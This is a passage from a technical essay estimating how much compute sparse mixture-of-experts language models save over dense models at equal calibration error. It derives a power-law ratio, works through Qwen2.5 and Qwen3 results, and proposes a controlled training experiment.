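In the image classifiers that Allingham and colleagues tested, the dense model was better calibrated than the sparse one, despite its higher log loss. The sparse model with two experts per patch also used about 22% more compute than the dense model. ECE did not fall steadily with size in either kind of model, so the difference in calibration can't be converted into a single amount of compute.

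Further training can also change the ratio, so a saving that holds for base models may not hold after post-training. When Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned their models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, the accuracy of a sparse model with 207 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 42.2%. The smallest dense model, with 125 million parameters, rose to 50.7%. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned the sparse models exactly as they did the dense ones, so better settings might have prevented the fall.

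Stated confidence is a special case because its ECE falls with model size mainly through rising accuracy. The compute ratio between sparse and dense models at equal calibration should therefore be close to the ratio at equal accuracy.

### From a difference in ECE to a ratio

Suppose the ECE of dense models falls as a power of compute, $\mathrm{ECE}=kC^{-b}$, and a sparse model has a lower ECE than a dense model with the same compute $C$. To match it, a dense model would need compute $C'$ such that

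$$\frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{dense}}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{sparse}}}=\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{C'}{C}=\left(\frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{dense}}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{sparse}}}\right)^{1/b}.$$

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not calculate such a ratio, but their next-token results for Qwen2.5 give a rough value of $b$. Between the models with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, ECE fell from 1.33 to 0.57 points while inference compute rose about 147-fold, so

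$$b\approx\frac{\ln(1.33/0.57)}{\ln 147}\approx 0.17.$$

With $b = 0.17$, a sparse model whose ECE is 10% lower than that of a dense model with the same compute matches a dense model with about $(1/0.9)^{1/0.17}$, or 1.85, times as much compute. At an ECE of 0.6 points, a 10% difference is only 0.06 points. The exponent $1/b$ is about 6, so an error of 1% in either ECE changes $R$ by about 6%.

The result also depends on which part of the curve $b$ comes from. The last column of the table uses the 95% range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give for each change in ECE, with the smaller model's ECE fixed at its measured value.

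| Qwen2.5 models compared | $b$ | Value of a 10% lower ECE | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 72B | 0.17 | 1.85 times the compute | 1.5 to 4.4 |
| 0.5B and 14B | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 14B and 72B | 0.08 | 3.9 times | 1.3 to no upper limit |

The data are consistent with a true curve that is flat from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters. In that case, $b$ is zero and the formula cannot be used. A sparse model with the same ECE would match dense models of every size in that range, and no amount of extra dense compute would match a sparse model with slightly lower ECE. The 3.9 in the last row is therefore not evidence that better calibration is especially valuable in large models.

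Part of the flatness arises because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.4 points on this test by chance. Subtracting 0.4 from both ends of the Qwen2.5 curve would double $b$ to about 0.35. This overcorrects, because chance adds less to the ECE of a poorly calibrated model, but it shows how strongly the test's size can affect $R$.

The value of $b$ also depends on the kind of compute. The calculation so far uses inference compute, which is proportional to the number of parameters. If developers train larger models on proportionally more text, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. If the extra text has no effect on calibration, $b$ is halved, and the same 10% difference corresponds to about 3.4 times the training compute.

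The formula uses only the dense models' exponent $b$, but the resulting $R$ holds at other scales only if sparse models have the same exponent. Otherwise, the ratio grows or shrinks with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents. That work concerns loss, and calibration may behave differently.

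### What a ratio of ten would mean

The dense Qwen3-32B does about ten times as many operations per token as the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the two were equally well calibrated and every smaller dense model were worse, $R$ would be about ten for inference, and also for training if both saw the same number of tokens. The sparse model would then provide that level of calibration with about a tenth of the computation, but would need about the same memory.

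Tao and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro give a lower figure. Without extended reasoning, the sparse model's ECE was slightly lower than the 14-billion-parameter dense model's and higher than the 32-billion-parameter one's. If we interpolate between those two, as Artetxe and colleagues did, a dense model would need about 15 or 16 billion parameters to match the sparse model's ECE for stated confidence, token probabilities or hedging, so $R$ is about 5. For agreement among repeated answers, it would need about 17 billion, so $R$ is nearly 6.

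The same method gives a ratio of about 7 for accuracy. The sparse model may therefore need less compute to match a dense model's ECE only because it needs less compute to match its accuracy. The four kinds of confidence agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because they all come from one sparse model on one set of questions, and the two dense models on either side of it may differ in post-training as well as size.

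With extended reasoning, the method fails. The sparse model's ECE for stated confidence was 6.8 points, lower than that of any dense Qwen3 model, so none of them matches it. For token probabilities, the dense models' ECE fell, rose and fell again with size. The curve passes through the sparse model's 8.0 points three times, at about 7, 10 and 17 billion parameters, which would make $R$ about 2.5, 3.4 or 5.5.

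On next tokens, the compute saving nearly disappears. Figures from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imply that dense Qwen3 base models have an ECE of about 0.87 to 0.91 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.63 to 0.67 at 14 billion. A power law through these endpoints reaches the sparse model's ECE of 0.743 points at roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters. Since the sparse model has about 3 billion active parameters, $R$ would be between 1 and 1.6. This estimate is uncertain because the fall in the dense models' ECE was not distinguishable from zero. An error of a tenth of a point in the sparse model's ECE would change $R$ by a factor of about four.

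Comparing one sparse model with one dense model cannot establish a compute ratio of ten, or any other, because a much smaller dense model might have been just as well calibrated. The ratio may also differ between kinds of confidence.

### An experiment to measure the ratio

A direct test would be to train perhaps six dense and six sparse base models on the same text in the same order, with the same tokeniser. Using base models avoids differences in post-training. The sizes should cover a range where the dense models' ECE is still falling, which for Qwen2.5 meant below 14 billion parameters. Training each size more than once would show how much ECE varies between runs.

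If every model sees the same number of tokens, the sparse and dense models differ only in compute per token. If they have equal total parameters and training compute, the sparse models need more tokens, and without enough new text they have to repeat some of it. Li and colleagues found that repetition did little harm to loss, but image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same images became overconfident on new ones. Training every model on the same number of tokens avoids this problem.

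Muennighoff and colleagues compared performance by training one model of each kind and finding the point in training at which the sparse model matched the dense one. Even if this method saves compute, it is unlikely to work for next-token ECE, which can drop early in training and then stay low. A model stopped partway through may also differ from one that completed a shorter run, because training usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

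The researchers would need to choose one measure of calibration in advance and test every model on the same documents. With $b$ at 0.17, estimating $R$ to within a factor of 1.5 requires measuring the relative difference in ECE to within about 7%, or 0.04 points when ECE is 0.6. With 96 documents, the range for the two largest sizes in the table was about 0.23 points either way. Narrowing it to 0.04 would take about thirty times as many documents, or roughly 2,800. With that many, the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model would also fall from about 0.4 points to less than 0.1.

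To estimate an uncertainty interval for the ratio $R$, the researchers could resample the documents and training runs many times, refitting both curves and recalculating $R$ each time. If some of the refitted dense curves are flat or rising, the data may support only a lower limit on $R$, or no value. Calculating the same ratio for log loss from the same models would show whether sparsity saves more or less compute for calibration than for prediction.

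Repeating the analysis after a simple correction, such as temperature scaling fitted on separate text, would also help. If the correction removes most of the ECE from both kinds of model, extra compute is an inefficient way to improve calibration, whatever the compute ratio between sparse and dense models.
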